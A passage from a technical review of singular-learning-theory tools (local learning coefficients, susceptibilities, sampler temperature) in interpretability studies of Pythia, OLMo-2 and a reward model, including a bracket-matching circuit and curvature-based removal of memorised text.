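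Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features at a time. They searched three layers of the larger Pythia-70M, with 32,768 features each. For 259 clusters (50.8%), they found a feature that was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. This is weak evidence that the two methods find the same functions, because many clusters consist almost entirely of one token, and a feature that responds to that token in any context could match.

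The clusters also held together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger models yielded only 241 to 358 clusters of their own. Gordon and colleagues attribute this partly to harder sampling and noisier distances in higher dimensions.

### A Gaussian in place of the posterior

Gordon and colleagues tested whether random noise in the weights would give the same clusters, which would mean that the clusters don't depend on the shape of the loss. They repeated the analysis on Pythia-14M with a plain Gaussian around w∗, using the same sampler with τ set to zero.

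Setting τ = 0 in the localized posterior leaves only the pull, so every weight has a standard deviation of 0.058 at γ = 300. If the sampler converges, the baseline is therefore the infinite-temperature limit at that γ, and the experiment compares two temperatures.

| | τ = 0 | τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 288 | 510 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 567 | 976 |
| Variety of tokens in a cluster (average entropy) | 0.94 | 1.23 |
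| Variance in the largest component | 87% | 71% |

The clusters covered about 21% of the tokens at τ = 0 and 64% at τ = 3, calculated by multiplying the number of clusters by their average size. At τ = 0, the separation between opening and closing quotation marks disappeared, as did the clusters for the bracket that opens an HTML tag, although a cluster for closing tags remained.

A change of scale can't explain this difference, because Gordon and colleagues standardize every component before clustering, so multiplying all the susceptibilities by a constant would not have changed the clusters. The loss term evidently affects which tokens appear similar, and the clusters on the colder side depend more on a token's function and less on its identity.

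It is less clear that the colder setting resolves finer structure in an intact network. Nothing prevents the Gaussian draws from raising the loss by a large amount, and noise of 0.058 in every weight may have damaged the model so badly that it lost distinctions between tokens. A narrower Gaussian that raised the loss by the same amount as the draws at τ = 3 would be a fairer control. If it also recovered the quotation marks, their recovery would depend on keeping the damage small rather than on the shape of the loss.

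The comparison bears on the assumption that M is below 30. If the loss were quadratic and Pythia-14M's steepest curvature were 30, the loss term at τ = 3 would shrink the variance of the draws by at most 23%, and by much less in most directions. That could hardly explain so many lost clusters, so the model probably has steeper directions or a loss that is far from quadratic at these distances. This evidence is indirect and comes from a much smaller model than Pythia-6.9B.

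Sampling at two temperatures is also not enough to tell whether patterns appear in order of frequency. Gordon and colleagues did not compare the frequencies of the patterns that vanished at τ = 0 with the frequencies of those that survived, although this would be a simple test of the cutoff idea and they already have the data.

### Choosing training data with susceptibilities

If susceptibilities correctly predict how a network responds to changes in its data, they should also help to choose data that produce a desired response. *Patterning* turns this into a method. Let the matrix χ hold the susceptibilities, with a row for each measured quantity and a column for each possible change in the data. A small change dh in the data shifts the measured quantities by

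dμ = χ dh,

up to a constant factor. For a desired shift dμ, the smallest suitable change in the data is dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none.

In the attention-only language model, the method reweights tokens according to the component that had separated the induction circuit. Giving more weight to tokens on the induction side made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. A second experiment used small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, one that checks whether the brackets nest correctly and one that only counts them. *Patterning* changed the proportion of networks that learned each rule by adding weight to examples that raise the LLC of the unwanted rule.

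Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used the method on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Such models tend to favour long and elaborately formatted answers. Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities for 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then retrained the model with weight

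1 + α(χ⁺dμ)ⱼ

on pair j, where α sets the strength of the intervention. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

On test questions where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs. Where the right answer had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect if the model relied less on style. The gain was 36 points on the harder chat questions and almost zero on code. Wang and colleagues defined the desired shift with losses on the same benchmark and chose α by its results, so the gain there is partly due to tuning.

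Accuracy also fell by 44 points on safety questions that a model should answer instead of refusing, when the right answer had the more elaborate style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed it by treating those pairs differently. Finding the cause this way is further evidence that the susceptibilities carry information about individual training pairs.

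### One setting for each model

These retraining experiments test susceptibilities against results that don't come from the sampler. They don't test the role of temperature, because the studies used only one temperature for each model.

| Source | Model | τ | γ | γ/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Murfet | Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Baker and colleagues | attention-only model, 3 million parameters | 30 | 300 | 10 |
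| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia, 14 to 160 million parameters | 3 | 300 | 100 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Wang and colleagues | reward model, 9 billion parameters | 300 | 50,000 | 167 |

Wang and colleagues varied the desired shift and the strength α, but not τ or γ. Baker and colleagues write that the effect of sampler settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood". The rows of the table differ in model and sampler as well as settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the settings. Only Gordon compares temperatures on the same model, using a baseline at τ = 0.

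Retraining could be a stronger test than counting clusters. One could compute weights at several temperatures, tune α separately for each, and compare the retrained models. If a change of τ only multiplied every susceptibility by the same factor, it would divide every weight's distance from 1 by that factor, and adjusting α would restore the original weights. Consistent differences between the models would therefore mean that temperature had changed which training examples appear to matter, and the models' accuracy would show which temperature had identified them best.

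## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues studied bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They first intervened on the network to locate the components that match brackets, then estimated the LLC of every attention head and MLP block at 154 checkpoints over a wide range of temperatures. They could therefore compare their sampling results with a circuit found without sampling. None of the Pythia studies described so far swept the temperature or had such a circuit to compare their results with.

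### Matching brackets

The string ( [ ] ) is correctly nested because every closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. A simple algorithm tracks the unmatched brackets with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. It adds the type of each opening bracket to the top of the stack and removes the top entry at each closing bracket. If the next bracket is a closing one, its type must match the top entry. The algorithm also gives the correct value of every intermediate quantity, such as the nesting depth, so researchers know what to look for inside the network.

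Most measurements used strings of 128 tokens with four types of bracket. Where a closing bracket came next, Pythia-1B's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. About three quarters of its errors were opening brackets, which the nesting rules usually allowed there. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

### Finding the circuit without sampling

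Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each component by setting its output to zero, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They also started from a network with components removed and restored them one by one until 80% of the preference had returned. Based on these results, attention patterns, and tests of what information each layer contains, they assigned 26 components to five stages of the algorithm.

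| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | the MLP block and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read the type on top of the stack | five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Choose the matching closing bracket | the MLP block of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | the MLP blocks of layers 13 to 15 |

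A component can affect accuracy without playing the role researchers assign to it, so they tested the roles separately. They found 24 directions in the network's activity that encode the contents of the stack, and removed them from the outputs of the eight components in the second stage. On new strings, accuracy at closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing three answer-encoding directions from 15 components lowered accuracy to 39.3%, while removing random directions again made almost no difference.

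This account is incomplete, because the model kept 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when 24 components could write only along the directions the researchers had identified. Removing the answer directions from any one of the last three MLP blocks also raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points, so these blocks work against the correct answer. For the comparison with geometry, Ji and colleagues therefore measured a component's causal effect by how much ablating it changes the model's predictions, whether it improves or worsens them.

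The roles of attention heads also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, ablating one head in layer 7 worsened the model's performance at step 1,000 but improved it at step 32,000. By then, another head in the same layer was helping. The interventions that confirmed the circuit used the finished model, so some of the 26 components may have had different roles earlier.

### Keeping the draws where the model still works

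Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component at a time. They expressed distances relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix or bias vector at the final checkpoint, so r = 0.1 moves each weight by about 10% of that size. They accepted a draw only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was at most 0.02 nats, the loss changed by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points. They applied the same limits a quarter of the way and halfway to the draw.

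They tested these limits on 33 components, comprising those in the circuit and seven others chosen at random. At r = 0.025, all 256 draws stayed within the limits for 99.96% of component-checkpoint pairs. That share fell to 88.5% at r = 0.1 and 52% at r = 0.2.

The researchers sampled from the Gaussian pull alone. To get the estimate at a given temperature, they weighted each draw by exp(−τK), where K is the draw's extra loss. The same draws can be reused for many temperatures, but only while the weights stay fairly equal. Once τ times the spread of K exceeds about 1, a few draws dominate the average and the estimate is unreliable.

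The colder settings used the soft count, which requires only the curvatures. Within the limits, the quadratic approximation behind it predicted the average rise in loss with an error of at most 0.04% at r = 0.025 and 0.65% at r = 0.1.

A head has 2.1 million weights and an MLP block has 33.6 million, too many to calculate every curvature. Ji and colleagues instead took four random starting vectors and, for each, multiplied by the Fisher matrix 32 times. The Lanczos method turns these products into a short weighted list of curvatures that approximates the whole spectrum. They used these lists to calculate the quadratic estimate at every τ and r for all 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint.

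### From total curvature to a count

At high temperature the estimate is τr²A, where A is half the sum of the component's curvatures. This "total curvature" almost completely determines the estimate up to a τr² of about 10, so changing the temperature in that range only rescales the estimate. The table shows how far the estimate falls below τr²A at lower temperatures, as a median over the 144 components.

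| Estimate divided by τr²A | τr² = 10² | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 8,000 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Step 143,000 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Many heads in the finished model have a total curvature of about 0.05, which gives an estimate of 0.5 at τr² = 10. At τr² = 10⁶, the median ratio gives such a head an estimate of about 2,150, equivalent to 4,300 fully constrained directions. Pure rescaling would have given 50,000. The estimate is lower because the steepest directions have each reached their maximum contribution of ½ at this setting, so it has become a count of directions.

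Between τr² = 10⁴ and 10⁶, the count grows roughly as (τr²)^0.6, so it roughly quadruples with each tenfold increase in τr². It grows faster over the next two tenfold increases, by factors of 6.7 and then 8.4, as many very shallow directions begin to contribute. There is no plateau of the kind Vaintrob predicted, which would appear as a factor close to 1.

If the spectrum follows a power law, growth with exponent 0.6 means that the curvatures fall off as i^(−1.7). The faster growth beyond 10⁶ suggests a flatter tail, closer to the exponent of 0.96 that Meterez and colleagues found for the Fisher matrix of whole language models.

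These figures are somewhat uncertain at low temperatures. Using 32 representative curvatures per starting vector could smooth out a short plateau, and so could taking the median over components. Ji and colleagues checked the method against independent draws only up to τr² = 10⁴, and the two agreed to within 10% in 99% of cases.

An estimate that is still growing almost in proportion to τr² at 10⁸ is far from the LLC. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the general point that Watanabe's formulas become exact with enough data, but that networks have so many dimensions that the errors with finite data can be enormous.

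At r = 0.1, Watanabe's τ of 636 gives τr² = 6.4, which is in the range where the estimate is just total curvature. Reaching τr² = 10⁴ at the same τ would require a radius of about four times the typical weight, far beyond the distance at which the model still works. For this data set, the estimate therefore cannot count directions in an intact Pythia-1B at the usual temperature.

### What each regime tracks

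Ji and colleagues tested whether these quantities reflect a component's role by comparing how they and the component's ablation effect changed between neighbouring checkpoints. They first removed the variation that the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step could explain. They also compared each component's geometry with the median ablation effect across the model and with the effect of another component chosen at random. The table gives median rank correlations.

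| Quantity | Own effect | Model-wide median effect | Random other component | Own effect, 26 circuit components | Own effect, 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Count at τr² = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Total curvature follows a component's own effect barely better than it follows the model-wide trend. An experiment with hybrid networks helps explain why. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints in their sample and measured how each group of weights changed a component's total curvature. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the changes. Earlier layers, which determine its input, accounted for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, changes in the input raised total curvature, while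 the component's own weights would have lowered it.

The cold count is much more specific to each component. The researchers calculated the 0.40 after removing the part that total curvature could explain, so the count also contains information that total curvature lacks. The same calculation at τr² = 10³ gives only 0.10. Cooling therefore does more than rescale the measurement here, although the extra information comes from the curvature spectrum and doesn't require sampling. The contrast between 0.40 and 0.13 may overstate how specific the count is, because removing total curvature's influence also removes much of the trend that all components share.

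For the circuit components, the correlation drops to 0.09. According to Ji and colleagues, the effect of these components grows along directions that the data already constrain. If the curvature of one direction doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, that direction's contribution nearly doubles at τr² = 10, from 0.0050 to 0.0098, but at τr² = 10⁶ it rises only from 0.4995 to 0.4998. A cold measurement can therefore detect that a component has acquired new constraints, but it barely changes when an existing function becomes stronger. The difference between circuit components and the others holds among heads and among MLP blocks separately, so it does not come from a different mix of the two.

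The gain curvature in the last row does better than either. It measures how steeply the divergence from the original predictions rises when we multiply a component's whole output by a number slightly above or below 1. This is unsurprising, because ablation multiplies the same output by 0. But gain curvature requires no posterior and no choice of temperature, and once we control for it, total curvature is almost unrelated to ablation.

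### Heads that cover for each other

Measuring components one at a time can mislead. At step 32,000, ablating all eight heads in layer 0 together reduced the preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but ablating them separately reduced it by a total of only 0.08, because the remaining heads compensated. By the end of training, the two figures were much closer, at 1.56 and 1.33.

The sum of the heads' total curvatures followed the sum of their separate effects on the predictions (0.71 for changes) but not their joint effect on the preference (0.03). When Ji and colleagues sampled all eight heads together at τr² = 10, the joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates in the finished model. At step 32,000, when the heads were compensating for each other most, it was only 2% below, which was within the sampling error. As in the earlier example of two heads that share one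 constraint, such a gap should be easier to see at lower temperatures, but Ji and colleagues measured it at only one temperature.

They also looked for interactions between pairs of components by measuring how much the joint effect of small changes to both differs from their separate effects. For 43 pairs from the circuit, this measure correlated only weakly over training with the corresponding interaction in full ablations, at 0.14 to 0.16 in three independent sets of strings. The correlation was about 0.05 for control pairs.

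### How cold can a real sampler go?

The count comes from a quadratic approximation, so Ji and colleagues also tried to sample the posterior of the true loss at several temperatures. They used a form of Langevin sampling that accepts or rejects each proposed step, so that the step size doesn't bias the result. The experiment covered seven components at six checkpoints, with three radii and five values of τ from 100 to a million. They ran the same sampler on both the true loss and the approximation.

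At r = 0.05 the two estimates agreed to within 1.2% at every temperature. But many chains failed the convergence tests at τ = 10⁵ and above, where the steepest directions force the sampler to take steps too small to explore the others. The chains that passed at the two smaller radii reached τr² values of at most about 225, and their estimates were still almost proportional to τ. So nobody has observed the estimate change from total curvature to a count in a converged chain in this model.

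For colder settings, they drew from the exact Gaussian posterior of the quadratic approximation and measured the true loss at each draw. At τr² = 10⁴, with a radius of 0.0125 and therefore a τ of 64 million, the difference between the true loss and its approximation typically changed the estimate by about 0.03%, and by less than 0.33% in nine cases out of ten. This is good evidence that the quadratic count describes the true loss close to the trained weights, but it does not cover other solutions further away.

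### Beyond the quadratic bowl

At larger distances the loss departs from the bowl. If one averages over draws from the pull and includes the opposite of every draw, the cubic terms cancel, leaving

average rise in loss ≈ r²A + r⁴B.

The quartic coefficient B is positive if the loss rises faster than it would in a quadratic bowl and negative if it starts to level off. Ji and colleagues calculated B by measuring the average rise at r, subtracting four times the rise at r/2, and dividing by ¾r⁴. The subtraction cancels A. At high temperature, B adds τr⁴B to the estimate, which is small near the trained weights but grows quickly with distance. For the MLP block in layer 2 at step 2,000, this term raised the estimate by about 8% at r = 0.15 and 44% at r = 0.4, where the draws no longer preserved the model's predictions.

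The ratio of B to A peaked between steps 128 and 512 and then declined. B also changed over training in much the same way across components (median pairwise rank correlation 0.93). After the usual adjustments, a component's B was, if anything, lower at the checkpoints where its ablation effect was larger. B is therefore a better measure of how the whole model responds to large disturbances than of any component's role.

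Yet ordinary SGLD estimates followed B. Over training, B's correlation with each component's SGLD estimate was 0.50 after adjusting for total curvature, while total curvature and gain curvature had correlations close to zero. These SGLD chains had moved so far from the trained weights that an expansion around those weights no longer applies, so B can only be a rough indicator of what the chains sampled.

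### What happened to standard SGLD

In the standard runs described at the start, noise increased the weights to about three times their typical size with the smaller step and almost seven times with the larger. Every chain ended outside the limits Ji and colleagues set for preserving predictions.

Many of the estimates were negative because, at the smaller step size, the sampler trained the model on the 128 strings in the sample while adding noise to its weights. When all the weights could change, the average loss at closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81, even though the model's predictions ended up far from the original ones.

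A much larger set of runs, with τ = 1.77 and almost no pull, was used to estimate all components at all checkpoints. The noise in each step was about 100,000 times larger than the loss gradient. When sampling moved all the weights of the fully trained network, the loss at closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that uniform guessing among the model's 50,304 tokens would give.

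Such a sampler can still produce a plausible curve over training. If the noise always damages the network until its loss is about 10, the estimate is τ times the difference between 10 and the loss of the undamaged checkpoint. The curve then looks like the training loss turned upside down, and the whole-model estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with minus the loss. The match was weaker after step 2,000, so the estimates also contained something else. Still, a rising LLC curve is poor evidence of growing complexity if nobody has checked how far the draws moved.

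The SGLD estimates of individual components also rose as the network learned to represent the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The correlation was 0.46 after the usual adjustments, but only 0.02 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints. The estimates and the representation share a slow trend, but the estimates do not indicate when the representation forms.

At the γ of about 700,000 that would keep the weights in place, the draws follow the pull. Their average loss still reveals total curvature, but random Gaussian noise of the same size would reveal it too, without a sampler. Getting a count would require raising τ along with γ, into the range where even the more careful sampler failed to converge.

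### The case for the usual settings

Researchers who use SGLD on large models appear not to have published a reply by early December 2026, but earlier work could support one. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates with a measurement that involves no sampling. They rounded every weight in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to one of n evenly spaced values, and found the smallest n that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats. A model with a higher LLC should need a larger n, because its parameters tolerate less error. For each model in their main comparison, this n rose linearly with the LLC estimate over much of training (R² = 0.98). They consider this an independent check that their estimates contain meaningful information about large models.

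The good fit is weaker evidence than it appears. Both quantities rose during training, and any two steadily rising quantities can fit a line well. The fits also left out some checkpoints, and the theory predicts a straight line for the logarithm of n, not for n itself, though the two are hard to distinguish over a narrow range. Above all, a rise of 0.5 nats is five times the loss change that Ji and colleagues allowed. Rounding the weights that coarsely is a large disturbance, so the sampler's estimate could agree with the rounding results because the sampler also strays far from the trained network. Such an estimate may well help predict how much a model can be compressed, even if it doesn't describe the loss close to the trained weights.

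Urdshals and colleagues also used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter, whereas Ji and colleagues tested only the plain version. They acknowledge that their estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true LLC.

"Standard settings" is a loose term. DevInterp's *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, which documents the software that Ji and colleagues ran, gives an example with τ = 30 and a step size of 0.001, and warns that "all sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters". Wang and colleagues used γ = 50,000 for their reward model, which they built on Google's Gemma 2. In Pythia-1B, where a typical weight is about 0.024, a pull of that strength would let each weight vary by about 19% of its typical size. The γ = 300 common in the Pythia studies would eventually allow 240%. The criticism therefore applies most to the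 weaker pulls, and the successful retraining of the reward model suggests that draws under a tighter pull can carry real information.

The tests covered one large model, so we don't know how far this extends to smaller networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that research on sampling has focused mostly on whether samplers visit enough different minima, and much less on how well they explore the neighbourhood of a single one.

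### Natural text and the choice of units

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimate and ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a correlation of 0.64. This comparison used τ = 1,000 and r = 0.1, where the estimate is practically the same as total curvature. When Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison on brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads alone it was slightly negative.

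Removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%. This result is less certain because the natural text contained only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. The researchers also had not identified a circuit for natural text, although the circuit for synthetic strings is clearly relevant to it.

Ji and colleagues took eight of the sampled weight settings for one head in layer 14 and kept only the part of its altered output that lay along the three answer directions. On synthetic strings, this part changed the model's predictions 67% as much as the full alteration did, compared with 3% to 4% for random sets of 94 directions. On these strings, sampling noise in the head therefore affected the predictions mainly through the variable that the circuit analysis had assigned to it. On natural text, the part along the three directions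 had only 5% of the full effect. For the MLP block in layer 11, the effect was not concentrated in the answer directions even on synthetic strings.

The units of distance also made a large difference. When the pull allowed every weight the same absolute variation, instead of variation in proportion to its typical size, the correlation with ablation rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. Halving or doubling τ or r hardly changed the ranking of 18 components in a smaller test, so in this range of temperatures, the shape of the pull affects which components appear important more than the temperature does.

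The choice of units also affects how a component appears to develop during training. In fixed units, the total curvature of the same layer-14 head started at 0.048, fell to 0.018 by step 2,000 and rose to 0.050 by the end. In units that grow with the weights, it rose from 0.001 to 0.050 with no early fall.

Ji and colleagues calculated the cold count only for synthetic strings and in fixed units. Repeating the calculation on natural text with both kinds of pull would show whether the relationship between the count and each component's own effect also depends on those choices.

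## Memorised text and general skills separated by loss curvature

The curvatures in Pythia-1B have no gaps, but temperature could still separate a network's abilities if each relied on its own range of curvatures and these ranges were far apart. Because the soft count's cutoff is gradual, two abilities whose curvatures differed tenfold would appear over nearly the same range of temperatures. If they differed a thousandfold, the loss would control one ability but hardly constrain the other at some temperatures.

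Researchers can also look for such ranges without sampling, by deleting the weights in low-curvature directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training data, and then tested which abilities had declined.

### Cutting a weight matrix by curvature

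Let W be one of the weight matrices in an MLP block, a its input, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to W is then gaᵀ. The Fisher matrix averages products of such gradients over the data, which gives far too many entries to compute for a large matrix. K-FAC, a standard approximation, averages aaᵀ and ggᵀ separately and multiplies the results. With vⱼ and uᵢ as the eigenvectors of these two averages, W splits into pieces,

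W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

and the curvature of each piece is the product of its two eigenvalues.

Merullo and colleagues computed the averages from about 20 million tokens. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They edited only two matrices in the MLP block of each layer from 23 to 25.

To measure recitation, they collected training passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, reproduced the next 48 exactly. A second set, which they did not use for tuning, contained famous quotations.

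| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorized quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| The same kind of question with a source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 95% |
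| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

The loss on ordinary text rose by about 0.18 nats. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Within BIG-Bench Hard, the score on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while the score on deductions about three objects rose from 56.4% to 60.8%. The bracket-matching task is uninformative because the unedited model already scored zero on it.

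Merullo and colleagues compared their method with Balanced Subnet, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn which weights to switch off. Balanced Subnet raised the ordinary loss slightly more but left the GSM8K score at 61.0%, so the size of the edit alone does not explain why their method harmed arithmetic. However, Balanced Subnet left 60% of the quotations intact, so it may have removed less of whatever arithmetic and recitation share.

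The recitation results support curvature less than they appear to, because a method that ignores it did about as well. Dropping the smallest singular values of a weight matrix reduced exact recitation to 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations, with a similar loss of performance. The curvature method did better on quotations in a model with a billion parameters, where 27.7% were still recited, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value method. It also did better in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. It cut the share of mislabelled images that received their wrong training label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of them, compared with 58.9% for the singular-value method. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

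The table ranks the abilities by sensitivity to the edit, but it doesn't show how far apart their curvatures are. Apart from recitation, the drops in performance change gradually from one ability to the next. Merullo and colleagues tried cutoffs from 60% to 90% while tuning, but they report task scores only for the edit they chose. Raising the cutoff step by step and recording where each ability failed would show whether any range of curvatures separates arithmetic from fact recall, or fact recall from logic.

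### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier researchers had associated memorization with high curvature, because a small change in the weights can sharply raise the loss on a memorized example. Merullo and colleagues instead associated memorized text with low curvature. Both findings can be right, since the first is about the loss on one example and the second is about the average loss.

Suppose there are a million training examples. A direction that stores one memorized passage might have a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest, which averages to 0.0001. A direction that every example uses might have a curvature of 1 for each of them, and so also on average. The memorized direction is then 100 times sharper than the shared one for its own passage, but 10,000 times flatter on average. With γ = 1, the loss controls the shared direction once τ exceeds 1, but controls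 the memorized one only once τ exceeds 10,000.

This also fits the high per-input LLCs of mislabelled MNIST digits. The average loss hardly constrains the directions that store these digits, so the sampled weights spread widely along those directions, and the loss on the memorised digit rises steeply.

If rarity makes a direction flat, the edit should damage rare facts most. Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data. The link between rarity and flatness may not hold for other kinds of curvature. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how the loss curves when the input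 changes instead of the weights, and found that this curvature does not reflect how many copies of an image the training data contained.

### From deleting weights to changing the temperature

The edit has a close counterpart in a tempered posterior whose pull is towards zero instead of towards the trained weights. Let a weight component have trained size c and curvature μ, so that the loss is ½μ(u − c)², and add a pull of strength g towards u = 0. The average of u over the draws is then

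c × τμ / (τμ + g).

At τ = 1,000 and g = 1, a component with curvature 0.1 keeps 99% of its trained size, while one with curvature 0.00001 keeps 1%. Heating therefore removes low-curvature components first, with a gradual cutoff, unlike the edit's sharp one.

The localized posterior behaves differently because it pulls the weights towards the trained network. In a quadratic bowl, a component's average stays at its trained value c at every temperature, and a low-curvature component gains noise of size r instead of disappearing. Deleting the component raises the loss by ½μc², while the noise raises it by up to ½μr² on average. If c is much smaller than r, the noise raises the loss far more than the deletion does. The edit's results therefore do not predict the order in which abilities would fail in a temperature sweep around OLMo-2, although both depend on curvature.

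### Where the separation fails

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the explanation in networks small enough for them to calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. They then kept only the part of a layer's weights that lay along the top eigenvectors of its Fisher matrix.

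In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as Bernstein and colleagues added eigenvectors, so no cutoff separated them.

They also measured what share of the training images contributed to each eigenvector in the first layer. This share fell about tenfold from the top of the spectrum to the bottom. Photographs dominated the top and noise images the bottom, as the averaging argument predicts. But when they instead gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels, mislabelled and normal photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum. This may be because mislabelled photographs still contain ordinary edges and textures.

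When Bernstein and colleagues removed the nine steepest directions for a single noise image, accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%, so the images evidently shared some of the directions that stored them. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) instead describes memorization as fitting nearly perpendicular directions, though it notes that verbatim recitation in language models may involve other mechanisms.

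The separation also depends on the data used to calculate the eigenvectors. In a late layer of the network trained on wrong labels, eigenvectors from correctly labelled photographs separated the two groups much better than eigenvectors from the full training set. When Bernstein and colleagues applied one cutoff to all layers at once, ignoring interactions between layers, the separation worked with the correctly labelled photographs but failed with the full set. Sampling a whole network on its training data at one temperature resembles the case that failed.

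Bernstein and colleagues' most encouraging result for temperature comes from in-context linear regression, where Carroll and colleagues saw a general solution appear and then fade. Bernstein and colleagues took transformers that had memorised their training tasks and removed low-curvature directions from an MLP block. This recovered about half of the performance on new tasks that the networks had lost since their best point in training, but worsened performance on the memorised tasks. The same edit to an attention layer worsened both. If raising the temperature brings back the general solution, it should also improve performance on new tasks and worsen it on memorised ones.

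### Weak features among the noise

A linear model explains why removing flat directions can also remove something useful. Each input in Bernstein and colleagues' "barcode" model has r informative features and d random ones, the barcode, which have variance 1 and no relation to the correct label. Some training labels are wrong. A regression fitted to n examples uses chance correlations with the barcode to reproduce the errors. If one deletes the barcode weights after training, the expected squared error on new data falls by

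σ² × d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With n = 1,010, r = 10 and d = 250, the reduction is about a third of σ².

In practice, nobody knows which features are the barcode, so one has to use curvature to choose which directions to delete. In a linear model, the curvature along a direction depends on how much the inputs vary along it. An informative feature stands out from the barcode only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.5 in this example. Below that threshold, the feature's direction mixes with the noise, as weak data directions do in the spherical Boltzmann machine, and deleting the flat directions also removes useful information. Deleting nothing works best when few labels are wrong, but an intermediate cutoff gives the lowest error when more are wrong.

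Arithmetic in OLMo-2 could be such a weak but useful feature. Merullo and colleagues do not settle whether the flat directions used for arithmetic hold memorized sums or a precise procedure that few texts use. Curvature alone cannot distinguish the two, and neither could a temperature that acts through curvature.

### Older multiscale pictures

The levels in the curvature spectrum are clearer in image classifiers. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, traced the largest Hessian eigenvalues to differences between classes. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, extended this to a typical pattern for C classes, shown here for C = 10.

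| Part of the spectrum | Number for ten classes | Source in the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | the average over all images |
| Next group | 9 | differences between classes |
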